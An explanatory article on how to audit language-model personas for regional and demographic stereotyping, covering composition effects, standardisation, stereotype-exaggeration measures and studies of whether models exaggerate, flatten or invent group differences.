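Even if perfect reference data show that robotics is the main interest of 12% of adults in Region A and 8% in Region B, the difference may have nothing to do with living in Region A.

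Let 20% of graduates and 4% of everyone else be interested in robotics, in both regions. Half of the adults in A are graduates, compared with a quarter in B. Then

A: 0.50 × 20% + 0.50 × 4% = 12%

B: 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%.

Graduates in region A are as likely to be interested in robotics as graduates in region B, and people without a degree also show the same level of interest in both regions. The whole gap comes from the regions' different shares of graduates, which statisticians call a composition effect.

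An attribute can create a difference in interest between regions only if it is correlated with the interest and the regions differ in it. Education and age could plausibly do this for interest in technology. The BBVA Foundation found that young people and those with more education expected more good from new technologies, although that is an attitude, not an interest. Sex is less likely to create such a difference, even for topics that interest one sex more, because most countries have about as many girls as boys. In the PISA data, 68% of girls and 54% of boys wanted to help protect the environment in their future jobs. If girls were 52% of students in one country and 48% in another, this 14-point gap would create a difference of only about 0.6 points between the countries.

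To remove a composition effect, an auditor can calculate what each region's share would be if all regions had the same mix of people:

standardised share = Σ w(e) × p(topic | region, e),

where e is a level of education and w(e) is that level's share in a standard population. In the example, regions A and B together are 37.5% graduates. With that as the standard, both regions have a share of 0.375 × 20% + 0.625 × 4% = 10%, and the gap disappears.

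The same calculation works for personas. The earlier example had robotics at 20% of personas for A and 4% for B. Suppose the model gave each region the right number of graduates, and the interests divided as follows:

| Share with robotics as main interest | People in A | People in B | Personas for A | Personas for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 20% | 20% | 34% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
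| All adults | 12% | 8% | 20% | 4% |
| Standardised | 10% | 10% | 16.5% | 5% |

Standardising by education reduces the gap between the personas from 16 points to 11.5, so education accounts for only 4.5 points of it. The real gap between the regions is smaller than the personas' gap among all adults, and it disappears among people with the same education.

A standardised share depends on the standard population when the gap between regions varies by education. If 22% of graduates and 2% of other people in A were interested in robotics, the region's total would still be 12%. With B's shares unchanged, a standard population with 75% graduates would give A 17% and B 16%, while one with 25% graduates would give A 7% and B 8%. An auditor should therefore publish the shares for each education group as well as the standardised total.

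The place may still matter when a gap in interests is a composition effect. Region A may have more graduates because it has more universities, and someone who grew up in region B might have become a robotics enthusiast if there had been a campus nearby. Standardising by education shows how much of the gap is associated with education, but not why the regions' education levels differ or how a person's interests would change if they moved.

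### Guesses about people from regional totals

Most published reference data give only a total for each country. It is easy to read too much into them. In the example, the region with more graduates also has more people interested in robotics, which suggests that graduates like robotics more. That happens to be true here, but the totals would be the same with these shares:

| Robotics as main interest | Region A | Region B |
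|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 4% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 9% |
| All adults | 12% | 8% |

Now graduates are less interested in robotics than other people in both regions. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals is called the ecological fallacy, and only data on individuals can reveal the mistake.

In the PISA results, patterns between countries can differ from patterns within them. On average across OECD countries, students who took part in at least one environmental activity scored higher than those who didn't, although this held in only about half of all the countries and economies with data and was reversed in around ten. Comparing countries could suggest the opposite, that students who take part know less. More than 90% of students took part in nine countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Cambodia, but none of the nine is among the seven top performers in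 environmental science, a group that includes Singapore, Japan, Estonia and Korea.

A persona writer who knew only the country totals could make the same mistake and give environmental hobbies to the weaker students in a class.

### When the profile already states an education

Many prompts specify more than a region. If a prompt asks for a graduate in Region A, the right benchmark is p(robotics | A, graduate), which is 20%, rather than the region's overall 12%. The share among graduates in Region B is also 20%. Once education is known, the region adds no information about robotics.

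A model can mistakenly count education twice. Suppose it has learned that graduates have a 20% chance of liking robotics, and that robotics is 1.2 times as common in A as in both regions combined and 0.8 times as common in B. If it multiplies these numbers, it assigns robotics to 24% of graduates in A and 16% in B. All three figures are accurate, but the regional ones already reflect how many graduates each region has.

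This affects audits that use matched prompts, such as prompts for a 34-year-old nurse in Kenya, Norway and Peru. The auditor should compare those personas with real nurses of about that age in each country. National totals aren't enough, because interests can differ between two countries overall but not between their nurses, or the reverse.

Survey samples quickly become too small when an auditor divides them into narrower groups. The 2024 Eurobarometer averaged 977 respondents per country. If 250 of 1,000 respondents are graduates, a 20% share among them has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is wider than the gap between regions A and B. If only 40 of those graduates are in their thirties, the margin grows to 12 points. An auditor can pool several years of data or use broader age groups, but often the data still can't settle the question for a detailed profile.

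### Right totals, wrong combinations

A composition effect among personas also depends on whether their other attributes combine as they do in real people. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, tested this on the same Korean personas that Song and Hong examined. According to Nvidia's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently. Bae therefore looked for distortions in the combinations of attributes that this assumption affects.

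Some single attributes matched official figures closely. The share of women was within 0.1 percentage points, and the average error for a province was 0.06 points. But the share of people with bachelor's degrees was 7.1 points too high, and the share of unmarried people was 9.3 points too low.

For combinations, Bae calculated Cramér's V with Bergsma's correction in both the personas and official statistics, then divided the personas' value by the official one. Bae counted a ratio below 0.7 as a failure, but describes this threshold as a rule of thumb.

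| Combination | V among personas | V in official data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

Men's and women's jobs are much more similar among the personas than in Korea. Women make up 29% of the personas who operate machines, against 10% in the labour statistics, and 39% of the managers, against 19%. They are underrepresented in clerical work, at 41% of the personas against 53% in the statistics. To check whether age could explain the surplus of women in male-dominated jobs, Bae standardised to the age structure in the Korean census, and the surplus remained.

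The personas' fields of study are even less connected to their work. Among education graduates, 83% of real people have professional jobs, compared with 40% of personas. The real figures come from a 2018 survey of recent graduates, so they are an imperfect match for personas of all ages. But the gap widened when Bae restricted the comparison to personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees.

Personas can pass the ratio test and still differ widely from real people. The link between sex, age and being in the labour force passed with a ratio of 1.09, but 61% of male personas in their twenties were in the labour force, against 45% of real men that age. Bae attributes part of this gap to definitions. The gap was larger for military service. Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26–29% of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty, compared with 1.1% of male personas aged 19 to 25.

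Whether the personas passed on sex and occupation depended partly on how Bae sorted their 2,120 job titles into nine official classes. Automatic rules gave the ratio of 0.58, which was a fail. After Bae reviewed 757 of the titles by hand, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just enough to pass, although the personas' jobs still differed less by sex than real people's jobs. The choice of reference data also affected the results for Nvidia's personas for India, where the share of women was clearly wrong in four occupational groups when compared with a recent labour survey and in seven when compared with the 2011 census.

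Neither Korean audit examined hobbies, but errors like these could affect them. If the example's figures for robotics held in Korea, having 7.1 percentage points too many graduates would raise the share of personas interested in robotics by about 1.1 points, even if the personas' hobbies matched those of real people at each level of education. Mismatched occupations could matter more, since the model reads the occupation before it writes the hobbies. An auditor who found too many robotics enthusiasts would have to compare personas with real people of the same occupation and level of education before attributing the excess to the model's stereotypes of Korea.

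## How can exaggeration be told from a real difference?

An auditor can tell exaggeration from a real difference by calculating the same statistic for people and for personas and comparing the results. For example, a Cramér's V of 0.33 among personas would be close to the truth if V were 0.30 among real people, but a large overstatement if it were 0.09.

### The same statistics for people and personas

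Chen defined several such comparisons for survey answers, and most of them also work for interests. One uses eta-squared (η²), the share of variation that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

Each person counts as 1 if robotics is their main interest and 0 if it isn't. In the running example, the real shares are 12% in Region A and 8% in Region B, so each region is 2 points from the overall 10%. The variation between groups is 0.02², or 0.0004. The total variation of a yes-or-no attribute is its share times one minus its share, here 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Dividing the variation between groups by the total gives η² = 0.0004/0.09 = 0.0044. The personas' shares are 20% and 4%, each 8 points from their overall 12%, so their η² is 0.08²/(0.12 × 0.88) = 0.0606.

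Chen's stereotyping index is the difference between the two values:

Δη² = η²(personas) − η²(people).

A positive index means that region predicts interest better among the personas than among people. η² treats answers as numbers, but topics such as "robotics" and "climate" have no numerical order, so an auditor has to calculate it one topic at a time. Cramér's V covers the whole table at once, and Chen uses the corresponding difference, ΔV = V(personas) − V(people).

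The gap ratio compares the distances between regions directly. With more than two regions, Chen takes the distance between the highest and the lowest:

gap ratio = gap among personas / gap among people.

The wrong-group rate is the fraction of topics for which the region with the highest share among the personas differs from the region with the highest share among people. The spurious-split rate is the fraction of topics for which the real gap is at most 10 percentage points but the model's gap is at least 25. The results for the running example follow.

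| Measure | People | Personas | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V, all topics | 0.09 | 0.33 | ΔV = 0.24 |
| Eta-squared, robotics | 0.004 | 0.061 | Δη² = 0.06 |
| Gap, robotics | 4 points | 16 points | Ratio of 4 |
| Gap, climate | 4 points | 18 points | Ratio of 4.5 |
| Region with most robotics | A | A | Right group |
| Region with most climate | B | B | Right group |

For the same personas, eta-squared is about 14 times as large but the gap in robotics is only four times as large, because eta-squared grows with the square of the gap. A reader who sees a claim that a model makes identity "14 times as predictive" can take the square root to get a rough idea of the gap ratio.

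Neither topic counts as a spurious split, because neither persona gap reaches 25 points. Chen's cut-offs suit attitudes better than interests, because half a population may share an attitude but few people share any one interest. If 2% of people in one region and 12% in another really had an interest, the gap would count as negligible, even though the interest is six times as common in the second region, so auditing interests requires smaller cut-offs.

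### Where these comparisons can mislead

Several of these measures ignore which region has the larger share. Suppose a model swapped the two regions' real shares for both robotics and climate, so that 8% of Region A's personas and 12% of Region B's were interested in robotics. ΔV and Δη² would be zero and the gap ratio would be 1, the same values as for a perfect match. Only the wrong-group rate would show that the model had the regions backwards.

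A different weakness of the wrong-group rate is that near-ties produce errors by chance. If the real shares were 12% and 11.5%, a second survey of 1,000 people per region would put the wrong region first about 36% of the time. A model that makes the same error has done no worse than a survey. Chen therefore also calculates the real share that a team gives up by choosing the model's region over the right one, which is half a percentage point in this example.

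The gap ratio becomes unstable when the real gap is small, because it divides by that gap. If the real shares for robotics came from a survey of 1,000 people per region, the 95% interval for the ratio of 4 would run from about 2.3 to 12. The estimate of the difference between the gaps would be more precise: 12 points, with an interval of 8.2 to 15.8.

Unequal sample sizes can also make regional differences look exaggerated. Like Cramér's V, η² is above zero by chance even when region has no effect. It then averages about (number of regions − 1)/(number of personas − 1), which is 0.19 for 100 personas from 20 countries, far above the real 0.004 for robotics. Chance also widens the gap between the highest and lowest regions. If 20 regions each had 100 personas and a true share of 10%, the expected gap would be about 11 points.

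This matters for Chen's own figures on values across countries. The human figures come from 91,774 respondents, but the models answered for only about 90 respondents per question, from 63 countries, an average of fewer than two per country. Chen describes checks for survey weights and repeated respondents but no correction for small groups, so the comparisons by country may overstate the models' exaggeration. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing, for each region, as many survey respondents as there are personas, calculating the statistic, and repeating the draw many times.

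### A theory of exaggeration

A model could have a gap ratio of 4 for many reasons, but one theory specifically predicts exaggeration. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) propose in *Stereotypes* that people judge a group by the traits that come to mind first, and that these are the group's most distinctive traits. They measure distinctiveness by the ratio of frequencies introduced earlier, also called the likelihood ratio.

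The ratio can be high even for a rare trait. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, and more are between 19 and 44. But the over-65s are the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the country, and many Americans think of its residents as elderly. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, which is a small share but a high one compared with other populations.

A group's stereotype depends on the comparison group as well as on the group itself. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the Irish seem red-haired next to other Europeans but Catholic next to the Scots. To test this, they showed participants 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore T-shirts of one colour and 12 wore another. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35% of participants misremembered the girls' less common colour as the more common one. The share was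 46% when none of the boys wore that colour, which made it distinctive of the girls.

That version had 301 participants. Across all experiments of this type, with 741 participants, the effect was 9.3 percentage points and appeared in five of six samples. In related experiments where the types had a natural order, it appeared in only three of five samples.

For groups that differ only slightly, the theory reduces to an equation with one parameter, γ (gamma):

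believed mean of group = (1 + γ) × real mean of group − γ × real mean of comparison group.

If γ is zero, the belief is accurate. If it is positive, people exaggerate the difference in the right direction. The same equation applies to the comparison group with the roles reversed, and subtracting one from the other gives

believed gap = (1 + 2γ) × real gap.

For a yes-or-no interest, the mean is the topic share, so the personas' shares can take the place of beliefs. For robotics:

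Region A: 20 = 12 + γ(12 − 8), so γ = 2.

Region B: 4 = 8 + γ(8 − 12), so γ = 1.

The fourfold gap gives 1 + 2γ = 4, so γ = 1.5, halfway between the values that fit each region separately. With γ = 1.5, the equation predicts 18% for A and 2% for B, and the personas are 2 points higher in both regions. No single γ can match the personas in both regions, because the equation moves the regions apart by equal amounts, which keeps their average at the real 10%, while the personas average 12%.

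One explanation is that the model likes robotics in general and adds 2 points everywhere, on top of exaggerating the regional difference. But the equation is only an approximation for groups that are nearly alike, and it can even predict negative shares. With γ = 3, Region B would have −4% robotics enthusiasts. Bordalo and colleagues also give a version without this problem, which multiplies each real share by its likelihood ratio raised to a power θ (theta), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

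believed share ∝ p(trait | group) × [p(trait | group) / p(trait | comparison group)]^θ.

With θ = 1.4, this version gives the following shares.

| Main interest | Personas for A | Predicted for A | Personas for B | Predicted for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 20% | 20.1% | 4% | 4.3% |
| Climate | 6% | 5.9% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Everything else | 74% | 74.0% | 72% | 74.3% |

A single parameter now accounts for nearly all of the robotics figures, without assuming that the model overstates interest in robotics in every region. The example is invented, so the fit is not evidence about real models. But it shows that when γ differs between two regions, an auditor should try the power version before concluding that the model overstates interest in a topic everywhere. The gap ratio and the change in the average are worth reporting separately, whichever version fits better.

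An auditor could test whether the theory holds for language models by asking for Irish personas alongside Scottish ones in one request and alongside Danish ones in another. If it does, the Irish personas should have different interests in the two requests.

### Models' beliefs about American parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, applied this equation to language models, but they studied political positions, not interests. They took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, on subjects such as health insurance, defence spending and abortion. They asked six models from 2023 and 2024 to place the Democratic and Republican parties on each question's scale, 20 times per question. They then compared these placements with the positions Democrats and Republicans in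 the survey gave for themselves. Survey respondents had also placed the two parties, so the models' placements can also be compared with people's.

They repeated the exercise with a questionnaire on moral values such as loyalty and fairness. The average values of γ were as follows.

| Who placed the parties | γ, political questions | γ, moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
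| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | – |

On the political questions, every model exaggerated more than people did. Results were less uniform on the moral questionnaire, where Llama 2 70B was almost accurate on average and Llama 3 8B's average exaggeration was below zero.

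The average γ for politics can mislead, because γ grows very large when the real gap is tiny. On women's rights, Republicans and Democrats differed by only 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, and survey respondents had a γ of 3.26. Without that question, their average would fall from 0.44 to about 0.13. Adding up the gaps over all ten questions before dividing gives a steadier measure. By that measure, the published averages give a gap ratio of 1.4 for survey respondents, 2.0 for Llama 2 70B and 3.2 for GPT-3.5. The models still exaggerate more than people do, but less than the values of γ suggest.

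Jeoung and colleagues calculated γ from the Republican side only. On defence spending, GPT-3.5 put Republicans at 6.7 and Democrats at 4.1, while the party members' own averages were 4.69 and 3.68. The Republican figures give a γ of 2.0 and the Democratic ones −0.4, because the model placed both parties too far towards higher spending. The robotics example has the same problem, but it is more severe in these real data. A γ of 2.0 for both parties would imply a gap five times the real one, but the model's gap was about 2.6 times the real one.

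Some of the exaggeration may also arise because the models were asked to place a party, while the reference data describe its supporters. A party's leaders and platform may be further from the centre than its voters, so placing the party beyond its voters' average may not be a mistake. Persona audits can avoid this mismatch by comparing individual personas with individual people.

### Sorting each region and topic

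Summary statistics such as ΔV can hide opposite errors, since a model may exaggerate one topic and flatten another. An auditor therefore also needs a verdict for each pair of region and topic, based on three quantities:

- the real gap, which is the region's real topic share minus the average of the other regions' shares
- the persona gap, which is the same difference among the personas
- the excess, which is the persona gap minus the real gap

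Each needs a 95% interval. For two regions, with n survey respondents and k personas in each, the standard error of the excess is

√( [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n + [q_A(1 − q_A) + q_B(1 − q_B)]/k ),

where p_A is the real share in Region A, q_A is the share among its personas, and so on. The interval extends about two standard errors either way. The part with n is the uncertainty of the reference data. Leaving it out treats a survey estimate as the exact truth and produces verdicts that another survey might overturn.

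Before looking at the results, the auditor also chooses the smallest gap that would matter in practice, here 3 percentage points. The verdict is the first row in the table that fits the results.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The interval for the excess lies entirely within ±3 points |
| Invented | The interval for the real gap lies entirely within ±3 points, and the interval for the persona gap lies entirely outside |
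| Reversed | The intervals for the real gap and the persona gap lie on opposite sides of zero |
| Exaggerated | Both intervals lie on the same side of zero, and the persona gap is larger, with an interval for the excess that excludes zero |
| Flattened | The interval for the real gap excludes zero, and the persona gap is smaller or absent, with an interval for the excess that excludes zero |
| Undecidable | None of the above |

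The following hypothetical cases use 1,000 personas per region and surveys of different sizes. All gaps are Region A minus Region B, in percentage points.

| Topic | Respondents per region | Real gap | Persona gap | Excess | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5,000 | 4 (2.8 to 5.2) | 4 (1.4 to 6.6) | 0 (−2.9 to 2.9) | Faithful |
| Chess | 3,000 | 0 (−1.5 to 1.5) | 10 (7.4 to 12.6) | 10 (7.0 to 13.0) | Invented |
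| Fishing | 1,000 | 7 (4.2 to 9.8) | −7 (−9.4 to −4.6) | −14 (−17.7 to −10.3) | Reversed |
| Robotics | 1,000 | 4 (1.4 to 6.6) | 16 (13.2 to 18.8) | 12 (8.2 to 15.8) | Exaggerated |
| Gardening | 1,000 | 10 (6.2 to 13.8) | 1 (−1.7 to 3.7) | −9 (−13.6 to −4.4) | Flattened |
| Robotics | 250 | 4 (−1.2 to 9.2) | 16 (13.2 to 18.8) | 12 (6.1 to 17.9) | Undecidable |

In the last row, the survey is too small to show whether the regions really differ, so the auditor can't choose between "exaggerated" and "invented". The excess is still clearly above zero, so the personas' gap is too large either way, which is worth reporting next to the verdict.

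"Faithful" is the hardest verdict to reach. The cooking personas match the survey exactly, yet they pass only narrowly, even with 5,000 respondents per region. With 1,000 respondents, roughly what the Eurobarometer has per country, the real gap alone would have a margin of error of 2.6 points. If the auditor had then chosen 2 points as the smallest gap that matters, the personas could not have passed, however many were generated. An audit that finds no significant excess therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate, because the survey may be too small to detect one.

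The intervals in the table cover only sampling error. Surveys that weight respondents or sample in clusters usually have wider margins than the formula gives, so the auditor should use the survey's published margins where they exist. Sources may also disagree by more than these margins. If a second survey of 1,000 people per region found that 9% were interested in robotics in both regions, the estimated real gap would be 0, with an interval of −2.5 to 2.5, and the verdict would change from "exaggerated" to "invented". A cautious auditor would use the range that covers both surveys, −2.5 to 6.6, and call the pair undecidable.

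The earlier advice about correcting for multiple tests and matching the reference data to any education or occupation given in the prompt also applies when judging whether a difference is exaggerated or real.

### Do national stereotypes hold any truth?

The theory of Bordalo and colleagues predicts that stereotypes exaggerate real differences, which psychologists call having a kernel of truth. Researchers dispute whether this holds for beliefs about nations, so an auditor without good reference data cannot safely assume that a regional pattern in the personas reflects any real difference.

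The best-known evidence against it is about personality. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. They compared these descriptions with personality tests of people from the same cultures. The tests were 11,479 ratings by someone who knew the person, from 47 cultures, and 25,732 self-reports, from 30 cultures.

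Perceived and measured traits were almost unrelated. Across cultures, the median correlation between a trait's perceived and measured levels was 0.04. Within cultures, the median agreement between the perceived and measured profiles was zero. Of the 47 cultures with ratings by others, only New Zealand, Australia, Poland and Lebanon showed significant positive agreement, and only Poland's also appeared in the self-reports. England's agreement was strongly negative, at −0.57.

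The perceived differences were also much larger than the measured ones. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, students rated the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points more conscientious than the typical Indonesian. The largest measured difference between any two cultures was 8 points. Canadians and Americans had similar measured personalities (agreement of 0.66) but described themselves in nearly opposite terms (−0.53). Under the sorting rule, many of these differences would count as invented or reversed, not exaggerated.

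*Unasked Questions* (Jussim, 2018) takes nearly the opposite view of stereotypes in general. It grants that some are inaccurate but calls stereotype accuracy "one of the largest and most replicable effects in all of social psychology". *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a blog post on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's website, says that more than 50 studies have tested the accuracy of demographic, national, political and other stereotypes. The post objects to the phrase "kernel of truth" because it implies that stereotypes are mostly false. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (Jussim, 2015) concludes that perceptions of groups are at least moderately accurate and often highly so.

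Terracciano and colleagues limit their claim to national character and accept that some other stereotypes are accurate. They note that people around the world consider women warmer and men more assertive, and that personality tests find small differences in the same directions. Bordalo and colleagues' short survey of the research also finds that accuracy depends on the group. Beliefs about race and gender are often roughly right, with errors in both directions, while beliefs about age groups and political parties tend more towards exaggeration.

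Critics of the national character study have questioned whether personality tests are a fair standard. One objection is that students in one country may rate people more generously than students in another. To check this, Terracciano and colleagues also asked participants outside the United States to rate the typical American, then subtracted that rating from their rating of their own compatriots. The median agreement with the test results stayed close to zero. Another objection is that people judge themselves and their acquaintances by local standards. A punctual person in a very punctual country may seem average there, which would hide real differences between countries. The researchers reply that the measured averages differ between cultures, and that self-reports and ratings by others show much the same differences.

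A later study, *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes* (2013), defends using the personality tests as the standard for accuracy and adds 3,323 descriptions from 26 cultures. This time participants described a typical adolescent, adult or old person of a given sex. Their descriptions agreed with other stereotypes of the same cultures but were only weakly related to the measured traits. The evidence that stereotypes of national personality are inaccurate is therefore stronger than Jussim's general claim suggests.

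Part of the wider disagreement may come from different meanings of "accurate". A correlation measures whether beliefs rise and fall with the facts, not how far the beliefs are from the facts. In the running example, the real gaps for robotics, climate and everything else are 4, −4 and 0 points, and the personas' gaps are 16, −18 and 2. The correlation between the two sets is 0.99, so the personas count as highly accurate by that measure even though they exaggerate the robotics and climate gaps at least fourfold.

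Neither side studied hobbies. Interests are easier to observe than conscientiousness, so beliefs about them could be more accurate, but an auditor can't assume so from this research. The personality study also casts doubt on using agreement between judges as a substitute for reference data, which is a common practice. About 81 people per culture described their own culture, and their average ratings were highly reliable, at 0.89 or above for every trait, but unrelated to the measured traits. Local judges can spot an implausible detail in a persona, but their agreement that a hobby is typical of their country doesn't establish how many people there have it, and neither does agreement between several language models.

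## Do models exaggerate, flatten or invent group differences?

Models make all three errors, sometimes in the same set of personas. *Missing the Margins*, by Sen, Lutz and colleagues, reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups. The results conflicted, with 29% of the papers reaching positive conclusions. Much of the conflict comes from researchers' different choices of questions, groups, prompts and statistics. The studies below cover attitudes, occupations, social norms and the interpretation of pictures, but none measured hobbies by region.

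### Attitudes in the United States and 63 countries

Chen found some of the largest exaggerations. For each question, Chen sampled about 100 real respondents, gave a model each person's demographic profile and asked how that person would answer. The US part of the study used ten questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as abortion, gun permits and confidence in banks, and its profiles included region, race, education and political views. The international part used 16 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as corruption, immigration and religion, and its profiles included country, age group and education. The four models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

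In the results below, a "pair" is one question combined with one way of grouping people, such as confidence in banks by political views. The figures for Sonnet come from prompts that asked for a single answer.

| | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap ratio, Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Median gap ratio, range over the four models | 1.3–4.1 | 2.0–4.7 |
| Wrong top group, Sonnet 4.6 | 50% of pairs | 72% of pairs |
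| Invented split, Sonnet 4.6 | – | 28% of pairs |

For Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, the share of invented splits reached 41%.

The most extreme cases concern politics. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures are about 10% for people and 60–69% for the models. Larger models did no better. With single answers, Sonnet exaggerated more than Haiku in both surveys, and Llama 3.3 70B more than Llama 3.1 8B.

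### Too few profiles per country

The international results are weaker than they look because the samples average only about 1.4 profiles per country for each question.

If a country has only one profile, its share of "high" answers can only be 0% or 100%, unless the model's two runs give different answers. With 63 countries, at least one will almost certainly score 100% and another 0%, so the model's gap between the highest and lowest countries will be 100 points even if country had no effect on its answers. If the real gap were 40 points, the gap ratio would be 2.5, the same as Sonnet's median. Several countries would also tie for first place, so naming the right one would be mostly luck.

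Chen's confidence intervals don't solve this problem, because they come from resampling the same few profiles.

The percentages give some idea of how much the small samples could matter. They match 23 wrong top groups and 9 invented splits out of 32 pairs, which is 16 questions with two groupings each, apparently country and education. If the model got the top country wrong on all 16 questions because the samples were so small, the other 7 wrong top groups would be among the 16 education pairs. That is 44%, close to the 50% in the US data.

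The invented splits probably concern education, because 63 countries would rarely all fall within 10 points of one another. Some of these splits may also be noise. With six education levels of 15 profiles each, and half of the answers high, chance alone would produce a gap of about 33 points between the highest and lowest levels, which is above Chen's cut-off of 25 for an invented split. But chance can't explain the worst case, a question about whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people. Respondents at different education levels differed by less than 5 points on it, and the model's answers differed by 74.

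The US samples are also small, with about 14 profiles for each of the seven political categories. By chance alone, political views would appear to explain about 6% of the variation in the models' answers, far below 67%. Chance therefore doesn't explain the extreme political results, but it could explain part of the smaller excesses.

Studies with better evidence on countries find less exaggeration. In the European study by Suchecki and Florès, which had 500 profiles per country, differences between countries were roughly 1.2 times as large in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers as in people's, and 0.8 times as large in GPT-5-mini's. These ratios compare the square roots of the variation that country explained. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports flattening in a comparison of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 28 scenarios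 about everyday behaviour, with prompts in English, Brazilian Portuguese, German, Simplified Chinese and Turkish. These results make it unlikely that models generally exaggerate national differences two- to fourfold.

### Personas for 41 occupations

Survey simulations start from the profile of a real person, but in the study closest to an audit of regional interests, the models invent the people. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations and compared the profiles with government labour statistics for 2023.

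The prompt named only the occupation and the United States. Each profile had seven fields, including gender, ethnicity and salary. The researchers collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000. They requested each profile separately, so a model couldn't adjust one profile to balance another.

In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of personas the same gender and Gemini 89%. This can exaggerate or flatten a difference. Suppose a model always chooses the majority gender. If women make up 60% of one occupation and 40% of another, the 20-point gap becomes 100 points. If women make up 60% of one and 90% of the other, all the personas in both will be women and the gap will disappear.

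The models didn't always choose the real majority. In 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation, or 16%, most personas had the gender that is in the minority among real workers. Twenty of those reversals put women in the majority in occupations that are mostly male. Several kinds of error therefore appear in the same collection:

| | Real workers | Personas | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among chefs | 23% | 59–100%, depending on the model | Majority reversed |
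| Women among software developers | 20% | 85% (Gemini) | Majority reversed |
| Variety of genders within an occupation (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.15 (Mistral) to 0.45 (Gemini) | Too little variety |
| Median pay gap in favour of men | $7,592 | $0 for three models, $750 for Gemini | Flattened |

The models seem to have assigned salaries by job, regardless of who holds it. The pay comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations per model, partly because if a model makes every truck driver a man, there are no women's salaries to compare with the men's.

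On average, the models understated White workers' share by 31 percentage points and Black workers' by 9, and overstated Hispanic workers' share by 17 points and Asian workers' by 12. In individual occupations, Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points, and Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. Gemini otherwise produced nearly as much racial variety within occupations as the real workforce has, so a model can have realistic variety and still get a group's share badly wrong.

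A small gap between groups can reflect a trait's near absence rather than balance, as the results for Black workers show. The share of Black workers varied less across the personas' occupations than across real ones, mainly because most of the personas' occupations had hardly any Black workers. Only a few, such as security guard and bus driver, had many. An interest could likewise seem evenly spread across regions because the model almost never gives it to anyone.

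The study's raw shares are safer evidence than its regression estimates, because the pooled estimate is hard to reconcile with those for individual models. When van der Linden and colleagues pooled the models, they estimated that women's share in the median occupation was 6.1 points too low. Their separate estimates were 7 to 11 points too high for three of the models and 7.6 points too low for Gemini.

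### Synthetic survey respondents

In a Pew Research Center experiment on American public opinion, synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Both findings fit the preference for typical answers described earlier. The simulations, called digital twins, did especially badly for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

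Whether models exaggerate or flatten group differences can also depend on the topic. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups differed in sex, age, education, ethnicity, income and employment. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in access to services and other experiences, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and ethnicity.

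Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. In the running example, the real shares for robotics are 12% and 8%, so the average of 10% is off by 2 points for each region. The personas' shares of 20% and 4% are off by 8 and 4 points, so they are also less accurate than the average.

Flattening alone can't produce such a result. If a model has the right average for two regions of equal size but makes the gap between them too small, its estimates lie between the average and the truth, so they are more accurate than the average. To do worse than the average, it would have to more than double the gap, reverse the order of the regions or get the overall level wrong. So the models that Ratto tested must have made at least some of these other errors.

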